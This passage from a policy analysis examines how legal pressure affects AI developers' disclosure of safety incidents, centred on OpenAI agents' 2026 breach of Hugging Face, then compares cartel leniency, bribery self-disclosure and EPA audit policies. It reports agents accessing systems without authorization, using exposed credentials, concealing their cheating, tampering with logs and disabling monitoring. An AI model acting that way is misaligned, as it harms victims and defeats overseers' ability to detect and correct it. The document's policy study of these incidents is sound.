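They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Later evidence weakens this conclusion, at least on the first part. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and had attempted to interfere with logs. On the third part, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" in August and wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". A state lawyer could quote those words as evidence of increased catastrophic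 risk. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures therefore made it easier to argue that the law had required it to report the breach to the state.

A mandatory report would in any case have been a poor substitute for voluntary disclosure. California requires only a very short report, while OpenAI published 37 pages. Nearly everything the public knows about what went wrong inside the company comes from journalists' sources or from documents that SB 53 would not have required even if the breach had qualified. If legal threats do suppress voluntary disclosure, existing reporting duties will not make up for the loss.

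### The investigations and lawsuits

The first official demands came from 15 state attorneys general (2026), who wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on August 3. They accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and told it to preserve its records, including those on internal reviews, earlier intrusions and safety concerns staff had raised. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely.

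The attorneys general drew much of their letter to OpenAI from the company's own posts. On July 28, OpenAI volunteered that its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Six days later, the attorneys general quoted that sentence and asked the company to preserve everything relating to it. They also copied their description of the tests they wanted stopped almost word for word from OpenAI's July 21 admission. Because the letter relied on press reports and Hugging Face's technical account too, they would probably have written anyway, but OpenAI's disclosures made their demands more precise.

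Alabama went further on August 24 by subpoenaing OpenAI for documents and data, which the state's Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Although the title names Altman, the subpoena is directed at the company and concerns whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws such as Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *MIT Technology Review* observed that states have to rely on laws like these because AI statutes give them little authority to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe.

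On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry with a letter to Altman that cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers from Altman the same day, after a New York Times report on how the agents had concealed their activity (Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

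Executives turn down such invitations for many reasons. Still, when a company publishes long reports but its chief executive won't answer questions about them, that fits the idea that the two face different risks. Colleagues and lawyers can check a company report before it appears, but a witness has to answer on the spot, and lying to Congress is a crime.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the remark that attracted most attention at the hearing. He proposed taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout. Johnson quotes him as saying that the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

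The report reads as a confession only if one replaces the AI agent with an employee, though a lawyer advising an AI company might still take this as a warning never to publish such a report. The main legal difficulty is that no employee did these things or told an agent to do them, and criminal statutes traditionally depend on human intent. Ohm acknowledged this difficulty at the hearing and urged Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face breach unless the platform counts as critical infrastructure.

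Private litigation has been limited. Hugging Face chose not to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. It seeks an order against further intrusions but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported.

### California's complaint

The most serious case so far is the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on November 16. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. The claims are civil and rest on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. Bonta names no executive, and the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and 100 unnamed "Does",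 a standard device for adding parties later.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state presents the figure as a sign that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". Bonta doesn't define a loss of control in that passage, so the incidents could range from trivial escapes to serious attacks.

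In the next paragraph Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. These are allegations, and a company disputing the scope of a subpoena isn't necessarily hiding anything. But they suggest that OpenAI was willing to give investigators a total number of incidents and much less willing to describe each one.

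Bonta's complaint also cites two of OpenAI's later publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The citation of the research paper should worry anyone who cares about disclosure, because the paper reported a general finding that other developers could use, and it still became part of a complaint against the company that published it.

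The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and restore money that people lost. It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. Courts can count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

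In a statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem all the major AI labs have found. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical report, the independent report, the notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing misalignment. The company said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

The complaint covers both the breach and OpenAI's promises of strict controls and constant oversight, which the state alleges were false. A developer could reduce its legal exposure on such claims by being more careful, which is obviously what Bonta wants, but it could also do so by promising less and publishing fewer details that contradict its promises.

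### Whether anyone faces prosecution

There is no public sign of a criminal investigation into the breach. Tucker reported that the FBI had announced none by September 24, although Hugging Face had contacted the bureau in July. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) found that prosecutors had filed no charges by October 13, and the reports on California's suit in November describe only civil claims. The FBI doesn't always announce its investigations, so a confidential one remains possible.

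FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a standard that would exclude OpenAI on the known facts. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less reassuring, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, was more open to a case. He told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly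 and caused substantial damage, and that it might want to "make an example" of one. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to operators of AI agents.

Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, argued to Johnson that the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had no idea they could do that, but that a developer can no longer plead ignorance after the second, third or fourth incident. If courts accept this, disclosing a near miss becomes riskier for executives, because it documents what they knew and makes it easier to charge them over the next incident. The added risk may be modest now that the whole industry has read about Hugging Face. It would be greater at a company that discovers an entirely new kind of failure, and the public has the most to learn from such a company.

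OpenAI does face a criminal investigation over a separate matter. Florida prosecutors opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man charged over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General. In June, Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman personally. So when OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach in July, its executives already knew that a state was willing to use criminal law against the company and to name its chief executive in a lawsuit. But they had few attractive alternatives to disclosure, given how much Hugging Face already knew.

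### Did legal pressure reduce disclosure?

OpenAI continued to make disclosures after the attorneys general wrote in August. It made its most damaging admissions two days after Alabama announced the first subpoena, and it disclosed the Australian intrusion and its monitoring failures in September and October.

But an investigation also strengthens the incentives to disclose. It raises p, because other incidents become more likely to come out, and it raises K, the penalty for concealment, because an executive who hides or destroys evidence may now be committing obstruction. A company under investigation may therefore publish more, while a competitor that isn't under investigation may see that company's troubles and decide to say nothing. OpenAI's behavior since August doesn't show whether that has happened. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the underlying problem that many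 incidents may never become public, so policymakers don't know how many there are.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report, because the company apparently spoke before any victim did. It is less impressive given its timing, within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission. The press was focused on OpenAI's larger scandal, and the 15 attorneys general had either just sent their letter or not yet sent it. Anthropic may also have expected outsiders to start looking for similar intrusions by its models. Its executives had little reason to fear prison, since the intent requirement protected them as much as it protected OpenAI's.

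The episode provides little evidence about criminal penalties for executives, mainly because of the intent requirement. Every known legal action over the breach is a civil action against a company. The episode shows how developers behaved when the likely consequences were a lawsuit and bad publicity, but not how they would have behaved if Altman had risked prison. There is also no comparison group, because all the large American developers were under the same federal law and learned of the Hugging Face breach in the same week. Disclosures rose sharply after July, but so did the effort that companies and outsiders put into finding incidents, and possibly the number of incidents.

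Arnold and Llerena come closest to arguing that punishing disclosure will reduce it. They warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. They suggest letting companies report in anonymous and aggregated form, so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. Their argument, made in July before the investigations began, is about scrutiny in general and doesn't mention prosecution, but California's use of the 80 incidents fits it well. No other developer has had to explain such a figure in court, perhaps only because no other has given one to a prosecutor.

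Others reply that OpenAI deserves no credit. *The worst people with the best AI*, a post on the personal blog classy.dk, at first praised the company's openness but then withdrew the praise, because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and would doubtless have identified the attacker. The post also accused Anthropic of having "sneaked out a similar story while the focus was on OpenAI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed one.

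The blogger is right about the July 21 admission. Kaplow and Shavell's Discount for confessing shrinks as detection becomes more certain, so an admission made after the victim has called the FBI should reduce the penalty very little. By the same reasoning, the accounts OpenAI disclosed on July 28 and the intrusions Anthropic reported should earn a much larger reduction, even if both companies chose a convenient moment. American law currently doesn't make this distinction. The attorneys general treated the July 28 disclosure as another item on their list, and SB 53 would not have required them to do otherwise.

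## Leniency for price-fixing and for bribery

American executives can go to prison for fixing prices or for bribing foreign officials, and the Justice Department rewards companies that report either crime. A company that confesses to price-fixing can usually protect its executives as well as itself, but one that confesses to bribery can protect only itself and has to give prosecutors the evidence against its own people.

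Price-fixing and bribery are deliberate and profitable, so neither is much like an AI safety incident. But they offer decades of evidence on what companies do when a report could send someone to prison.

### The cartel policy that failed and the one that worked

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly agree on prices, divide up customers or rig bids. In 1978 the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division began offering freedom from prosecution to cartel members that confessed before an investigation had started. Prosecutors kept wide discretion over whether to grant it. A department official conceded in *Fighting Cartels*, a speech about the program, that the offer drew few applications and exposed no international cartels. *Status Report* (Hammond 2002) put the rate at roughly one application a year.

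The Division rewrote the policy in August 1993. Leniency became automatic for the first company to report a cartel that the Division wasn't already investigating. A company could also qualify after an investigation had begun, though not automatically. When a company earned automatic leniency, all the directors, officers and employees who confessed and cooperated alongside it also escaped prosecution.

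The Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* sets six conditions for automatic leniency. One is that the Antitrust Division has not already heard about the cartel from another source, so a company that hesitates may lose its place to a rival. The company must also leave the cartel promptly, cooperate fully and repay victims where possible, and it must not have led the cartel or forced others to join. In 1994 the department's *Leniency Policy for Individuals* added a route for people who approach the Division on their own, so an executive can confess even if the company prefers to stay silent.

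Applications rose to more than one a month, according to Hammond. Arnold & Porter's *A Forgiving Policy* (2000), a law firm's guide, puts the rate at about two a month by 2000. Some companies called the Division less than one business day after another member of their cartel had taken first place in line for leniency.

The maximum prison sentence for price-fixing was three years both before and after 1993, so a harsher statute can't explain the rise in reports. The biggest change was in q, the chance that a report leads to punishment. From 1978 to 1993, executives faced prison, leniency was at prosecutors' discretion, and about one company a year came forward. That is a discouraging precedent for any law that threatens AI executives with prison and leaves leniency to prosecutors.

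But the Division made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from protecting executives. It also pursued international cartels harder in the 1990s and won much larger fines, which made staying silent riskier.

When the auction house Christie's received leniency for price-fixing, only the individuals who cooperated benefited. Christie's and its rival Sotheby's had fixed the commissions they charged sellers. Christie's confessed first and paid no criminal fine. Sotheby's pleaded guilty and paid $45 million, and its former chairman, Alfred Taubman, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Christopher Davidge, a former chief executive of Christie's, cooperated and avoided prosecution. Prosecutors indicted Anthony Tennant, a former chairman of Christie's, but he stayed in Britain and never stood trial.

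The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing to ten years and reduced the civil damages that a confession could bring. If four companies each overcharge their customers by $50 million, the customers can normally sue any one of them for triple the whole cartel's overcharge, or $600 million. Under the 2004 law, a leniency recipient that helps the customers with their case owes only the $50 million from its own sales.

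Congress increased the punishment and cut the civil cost of confessing at the same time, so the effect of either can't be isolated from later application numbers. Some lawyers were unimpressed with the damages provision of the law, known as ACPERA. John Taladay's article *Why ACPERA Isn't Working and How to Fix It* appeared in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency… Where Do Things Stand?* (2019).

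### Did leniency reduce the number of cartels?

More leniency applications don't necessarily mean fewer cartels. Some companies may have confessed to cartels that were already falling apart or that investigators were about to find. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so it is hard to measure whether a policy prevents cartels.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) tested the effects of leniency indirectly, using every set of cartel charges the department issued over twenty years. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump as soon as the policy starts. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later drop below their old level because there are fewer to find. Discoveries rose around 1993 and then fell, and Miller's statistical tests were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

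This is still a before-and-after comparison in one country, and other changes in the 1990s could have contributed. A broader analysis of more than 500 cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up, but found some sign that fewer formed.

Laboratory experiments isolate the mechanism better. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), subjects played competing sellers who could agree on prices and then report the agreement. Without leniency, enforcement reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in the ones that formed, because subjects used the fines to punish partners who cheated. Leniency deterred more cartels, but the surviving ones became more stable. When the experimenters paid subjects for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

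*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment that varied the size of the fine and the chance that the authorities would find a cartel without help. With leniency for the first to report, a high fine deterred cartels strongly even when that chance was zero. Subjects stayed out of cartels mainly because they didn't trust their partners. Without leniency, that chance mattered more.

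This result is consistent with the reporting inequality, in which a harsher sanction makes silence worse only if someone might discover the offense, because a partner who might confess is a source of detection. Suppose investigators will never find a cartel themselves, but a member thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will report it. If the sanction is 100, the expected sanction for staying silent is 30. If the sanction doubles, the expected sanction for silence rises to 60, while the first to confess still receives no sanction.

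*Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, a theoretical study, distinguishes two motives for applying for leniency. A company may fear that the authorities will convict it without anyone's help (the "prosecution effect") or that another company will apply first (the "pre-emption effect"). Cartel authorities can use both fears to encourage applications.

### When managers are exposed and the company is not

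The European Commission, which prosecutes the largest European cartels, can fine companies but not the people who ran the cartel. Whelan (2022), in *Reforming the European Commission's Enforcement of Cartel Law*, argues that it should be able to fine those people too, because company fines alone don't deter enough. Some member states do punish individuals. In Germany, for example, bid rigging is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

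Before 2019, this meant that a company could confess and escape its fine but leave its managers open to punishment under national law. The European Union tried to remove this conflict with the ECN+ Directive, which it adopted in December 2018 to strengthen national competition authorities. According to the directive's preamble, uncertainty about whether managers would face fines, disqualification or imprisonment could stop companies from applying for leniency.

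When a company applies for immunity, Article 23 protects its current and former directors, managers and other staff from sanctions in administrative and non-criminal court proceedings, according to the law firm De Brauw (2019). These people must cooperate with the competition authority, and the company must have applied before they learned that the authority was investigating. To be protected in criminal proceedings, they must also cooperate with the prosecutor. Countries whose legal principles don't allow a guaranteed pardon may instead waive or reduce the sentence, depending on how much the person's help outweighs the interest in punishment.

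Article 23 is some of the most direct evidence that lawmakers in another field have taken the AI objection seriously. They concluded that a company might keep quiet to protect its managers, even when confessing would save it a very large fine. They relied on judgment, with no measurement of how many applications the risk had prevented. Applications rose in many countries after the directive's 2021 deadline, but these included countries outside Europe, so recovery from the pandemic explains the rise at least as well as the directive does.

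In *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights*, the OECD notes that criminal sanctions may lead individuals to press their companies to apply for leniency, but may also make companies more vigilant and lead them to adopt stricter methods of avoiding detection and defection. It gives the second effect as one possible reason for a fall in applications but doesn't estimate its size. The evidence from countries that made cartels a crime therefore doesn't settle which effect is larger.

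### Why applications fell

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). The OECD's later ten-year review gives the yearly changes for a sample that excludes the United States. The approximate levels below are calculated from those changes, with 2015 set at 100.

| Year | Change in applications | Level (2015 = 100) |
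|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The worst year for leniency applications was 2020, when surprise inspections of company offices also fell by 64%. Companies had less reason to confess when an inspection was less likely, though the pandemic also disrupted legal departments. In 2023 authorities received 383 applications, the most since 2016, according to the OECD (2025). The total fell in 2024 to more than a third below its 2015 level.

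Private damages may explain part of the long decline in leniency applications. A company that confesses avoids the authority's fine but typically still faces lawsuits from customers, who can use the authority's decision against it. In Competition Policy International's *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement*, OECD staff found that applications fell faster in several countries where such lawsuits had recently become possible. They also found steep declines where such lawsuits were long established, including the United States, so damages can't be the whole explanation.

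The OECD offers several other explanations for the fall in leniency applications. Cartels have grown more complex, which makes cooperation more expensive. Applications may also decline once a new program has exposed the older cartels. Earlier cases may have deterred companies from forming cartels, in which case the fall is good news. More worryingly, authorities may have come to rely on confessions and done less detective work of their own, which gave companies less reason to confess. A regulator that depends on AI developers to report their own incidents could make the same mistake.

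American leniency applications also fell for several years before 2022, according to a post on JD Supra, a legal news site. In April 2022 the Antitrust Division changed its corporate leniency policy for the first time since 1993 (Price and Burnham 2022, *Antitrust Division Updates*). It began requiring companies to report promptly after discovering a cartel. Two years later an official said that applications had risen steadily since the pandemic (Wilts and Vickers 2024, *Leniency applications steadily increased post-pandemic*).

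Prosecutors have since become more aggressive. The Division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, and courts imposed over 1,200% more days of prison in its cases than the year before, according to Sidley's *New US DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026). The increase is so large partly because the starting point was very low. It will help test whether more prison time leads to more confessions or fewer, but the results will be hard to interpret because the Division has also started paying whistleblowers. Another official expected "material changes" to leniency as well, according to Wilts's *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program* (2025).

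Leniency still matters for the biggest cases. In 2025, two of the European Commission's three cartel cases and all three of Britain's began with leniency applications, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. One company avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion for its part in a car-battery cartel. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that only 11% of the enforcement actions it surveyed for 2025 began with a leniency application, but those actions included cases against companies for abusing a dominant position, which a company usually does alone and for which authorities rarely offer leniency.

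### Bribery: the company goes free and the executive does not

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies, and foreign ones that sell shares in the United States, to bribe foreign officials. For decades, companies that reported their own bribery could hope for leniency but had no written terms to rely on. The Justice Department published the first formal terms in 2016, made them permanent in 2017 and extended them to other corporate crimes in 2023 (Andrews, Lew et al., *The Disclosure Calculus*, 2026).

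At first the Department of Justice promised only to consider not charging a company that met the policy's conditions. It later promised a presumption against charging, and since May 2025 it has promised not to charge. In March 2026 it extended the policy to every federal corporate crime except antitrust. To qualify, a company must voluntarily report the crime, cooperate fully and fix the causes, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. The company must also give up its profits from the crime, and the department publishes the decision.

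A report doesn't count as voluntary if the department already knows about the crime or is about to find out. The company must also come forward reasonably soon. If it reports in good faith but misses one of these requirements, it can still get 50% to 75% off the low end of the usual fine range and an agreement that avoids prosecution.

None of this protects executives, because the policy applies only to companies, as A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* points out. The Department of Justice's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, which the current policy closely follows, requires companies to identify everyone involved "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". When Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, announced the 2026 policy, he said the department rewards companies "so that we may hold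 accountable the individual wrongdoers".

According to Steptoe's *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*, the first company to benefit from the policy was Balt SAS, a French medical device maker that had reported foreign bribery. The decision came within about ten days of the policy's release. McCullough, Moss and Moore (2026) highlighted its focus on individuals in *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

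The bribery policy can work well when a sales manager bribes a ministry abroad, because a board in New York may have little sympathy for the manager. It works less well when senior executives are involved, and earlier versions made this worse by listing their involvement as a reason not to drop the case. General Cable, a wire manufacturer, reported its bribery and cooperated, but in 2016 it still paid a $20 million penalty, partly because senior executives had knowingly failed to control the payments. The 2025 version no longer names executive involvement as an aggravating circumstance, though prosecutors can still consider how serious the offense was.

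Nobody outside the department knows what share of companies report the bribery they find. By early 2023 the department had not said how many of its investigations began with voluntary disclosures, according to another post on JD Supra. In 2025 it announced five decisions not to charge a company, as Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* notes. That is few for a country with thousands of multinational companies, but the department also paused and then narrowed its enforcement of the bribery law that year, so companies may have expected it not to investigate them.

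The department's Fraud Section, which handles foreign bribery, health-care fraud and financial fraud, settled with 12 companies and convicted 235 individuals in 2025, according to the law firm Cahill. These figures show that the section prosecutes people far more often than companies. They don't measure an executive's risk after disclosure, because many of those convicted had probably never worked for a company that reported anything.

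Andrews and colleagues, who advise companies on this decision, describe why some stay silent. The department may never find out, an investigation is expensive and disruptive, and publicity can bring lawsuits. A company caught later can also still earn a large discount by cooperating, which was up to 50% under the 2025 version.

An example shows how much those last terms weaken the incentive. Suppose a company made $40 million from bribery, would ordinarily face a $100 million fine and has a 10% chance of discovery. If it reports, it gives up the $40 million and also pays for the investigation. If it stays silent and cooperates only when caught, its expected loss is $9 million, which is 10% of the combined $40 million profit and halved fine of $50 million. A guarantee of avoiding prosecution doesn't by itself make reporting cheaper than silence, though a much larger chance of discovery could.

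Companies that wait too long to report bribery can also get large reductions in their penalties. In 2023, prosecutors decided that Albemarle, a chemical company, had reported too late, about nine months after it obtained evidence of bribery. They still cut its penalty by 45% because it had cooperated and overhauled its business.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer whose agent escapes usually has no partner in the offense. Its executives may fear detection by investigators, victims or journalists, but not that a co-conspirator will confess first and receive the only pardon. That second fear accounted for most of the effect in the experiments of Bigoni and colleagues. The surge of applications after 1993 is therefore a poor guide to how many AI incidents a similar offer would bring in.

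Employees could replace some of that pressure. The Antitrust Division recently paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information that led to criminal charges. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) quotes Daniel Glad, a Division official, warning that a company that treats a cartel as a slow internal matter risks having its own employees report it first. The department's criminal policy also encourages companies to report quickly. Under a program it began in 2024, a company that receives an internal complaint can still qualify for leniency if it reports within 120 days, even if the whistleblower reached prosecutors first.

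An AI safety researcher who has seen the logs could expose an incident, much as a nervous cartel member can expose a cartel. The experiments with rewards suggest that this might be powerful, although their subjects were reporting a deliberate agreement and knew exactly what had happened. Executives could also respond by telling fewer people about incidents, as the OECD fears cartels do. That would be especially harmful in AI, because engineers who don't hear about an escape can't help prevent the next one.

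Rewarding only the first report makes little sense for AI incidents. In a cartel case, the first member to confess can usually expose all the others, so prosecutors gain less from the second confession. But if two developers' agents escape through the same software flaw, the second report may reveal different victims or a different monitoring failure. A regulator would want both reports, and would want the second developer to report quickly without worrying that a competitor had already used up the available leniency.

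Offering complete immunity is also riskier when there is no cartel. More generous leniency deters price-fixing because each participant can no longer trust the others to stay silent. An AI developer acting alone has no accomplices who might report it, so a promise of immunity does not deter it in this way, and the partial discounts in Kaplow and Shavell's theory fit this case better.

The certainty of the 1993 policy would transfer more easily to AI incidents, because its value to an executive doesn't depend on having co-conspirators. A law could specify which incidents qualify, how quickly the company must report and what protection follows. It would be harder to write than the cartel policy, because lawyers have understood price-fixing for decades, while losing control of an AI agent can mean many things.

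The protection would also have to cover the people who decide whether to report, which the bribery policy doesn't do. If Congress made chief executives criminally responsible for safety incidents, a company seeking the bribery policy's benefits would have to supply evidence against its own chief executive. A board could insist on reporting, but only if it learned of the incident from someone other than the chief executive. The cartel policy and Article 23 avoid this problem by protecting executives who cooperate, though some guilty people go free as a result.

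The Justice Department's 2026 policy already covers AI developers, because it applies to almost all federal corporate crime. A report made only to a state or a civil regulator generally doesn't qualify as voluntary disclosure, although prosecutors can make exceptions for good faith. A developer that tells California's emergency office about an incident would therefore also have to tell the department to be sure of the policy's benefit. If the Hugging Face breach had been a crime, OpenAI's admission might still have come too late, because Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI, which is part of the department.

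Amnesty Plus, a practice in cartel enforcement, does not require a co-conspirator. A company that is too late to win leniency for one cartel can report a second, unrelated one. It pays no fine for the second, its cooperating executives escape prosecution for it, and it gets an extra discount on its fine for the first. Hammond wrote in 2002 that more than half of the roughly 30 grand juries then investigating international cartels had started with evidence from an investigation of a different industry.

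A regulator investigating one AI incident could likewise reduce the penalty for each earlier incident the developer describes in full. Such an offer would have given OpenAI a reason to detail the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted to California.

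## Environmental audit privilege and immunity laws

Pollution violations resemble AI safety incidents more closely than price-fixing or bribery does. Most involve no conspiracy. A company spills a chemical, misreads a permit or forgets to file a report, and often nobody knows until it audits its own operations. Since the 1980s, companies have complained that an honest environmental audit gives prosecutors a written list of their offenses.

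The federal government reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations but kept the right to prosecute managers. About half the states went further by making audits confidential, waiving penalties, or both. Because the states chose different rules, researchers can compare what companies did under each.

### The federal Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. The agency divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rules, and the other punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the whole punitive part for a company that meets nine conditions, which it set out in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000):

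1. The company found the violation through an audit or a proper compliance system.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that revealed it.
3. The company told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before an investigation, a citizens' complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before regulators were about to find the violation themselves.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
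6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The facility had no similar violation in the past three years, and the company had no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperates and provides the information the EPA needs.

A company that meets every condition except the first still gets 75% off the punitive part.

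Suppose a factory saved $30,000 by skipping required tests and would normally owe another $200,000 as punishment. If it reports the violation and meets all nine conditions, it pays $30,000. If it reports but found the violation by chance, it pays $80,000. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected cost is $23,000. A report that meets all nine conditions costs less than silence only if the chance of detection exceeds 13%. The policy is therefore most attractive for violations that saved the company very little, as Stafford noted in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007).

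The second condition concerns only how the company found the violation. A company that voluntarily looks for violations can still get the reduction if it finds one that it must then report by law. The EPA therefore rewards companies for investigating themselves as well as for disclosing what they find, which partly addresses Arlen's concern that liability discourages such investigations. The policy has also served as a model for a proposed safe harbor for AI audits.

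The 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to think a violation may have occurred, even if no executive has heard about it. If an AI law had the same rule and treated the unauthorized internet access by OpenAI's agents in late May as a violation, OpenAI's deadline for reporting it would have passed in June, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The eighth condition could exclude the near misses that regulators most want to hear about, because it covers violations that "may have presented" a serious danger as well as those that caused harm. Hester's *Privilege by Design* reports that the EPA invoked this exclusion fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, a period in which nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations. Hester still considers the vague wording a deterrent, especially for companies with the most serious reasons to audit. A company's lawyer has to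 advise on the wording before knowing how leniently the agency will read it.

### What managers risk

The EPA recommends criminal cases to the Justice Department, which decides independently whether to bring charges. If a company meets conditions two to nine, acts in good faith and adopts a system to prevent similar violations, the EPA will generally not recommend prosecuting it. The company loses this protection if senior officials knowingly took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or if its management tended to conceal or condone violations.

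EPA reserves the right to recommend charges against managers and employees whether or not it recommends charges against their company. A company that reports a possible crime must give investigators access to all its employees, including those who conducted the audit, and to the relevant part of the audit report. Reporting therefore makes charges against the company less likely, but may well make charges against the responsible manager more likely.

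As with the Justice Department's bribery policy, this works badly when the offender controls the decision to report. The company could also lose its own protection if its chief executive was involved.

A company no longer qualifies under the Audit Policy if a whistleblower reports to the government first, because the policy has no grace period like the Justice Department's 120 days.

### How much companies use it

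By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's audit policy. In a survey of users, 88% told the EPA they would use the policy again, though the survey didn't include companies that had decided against reporting. Stafford found that 1,158 facilities disclosed violations in 2001, only about one in every thousand that the EPA regulated.

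The EPA moved disclosures of civil violations to an online portal in 2015, after their number had strained its ability to resolve them. Annual disclosures then rose by 75%, to about 545, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half concerned one law on emergency planning and the reporting of hazardous chemicals.

The portal automatically confirms that the EPA will not penalize certain minor violations. For other violations, Hester explains, the company receives only an acknowledgment. If the EPA later brings a case, the company then finds out whether it qualifies for a reduced penalty. The protection is therefore less certain for more serious violations. Companies report potential crimes separately, to people rather than to the automated system.

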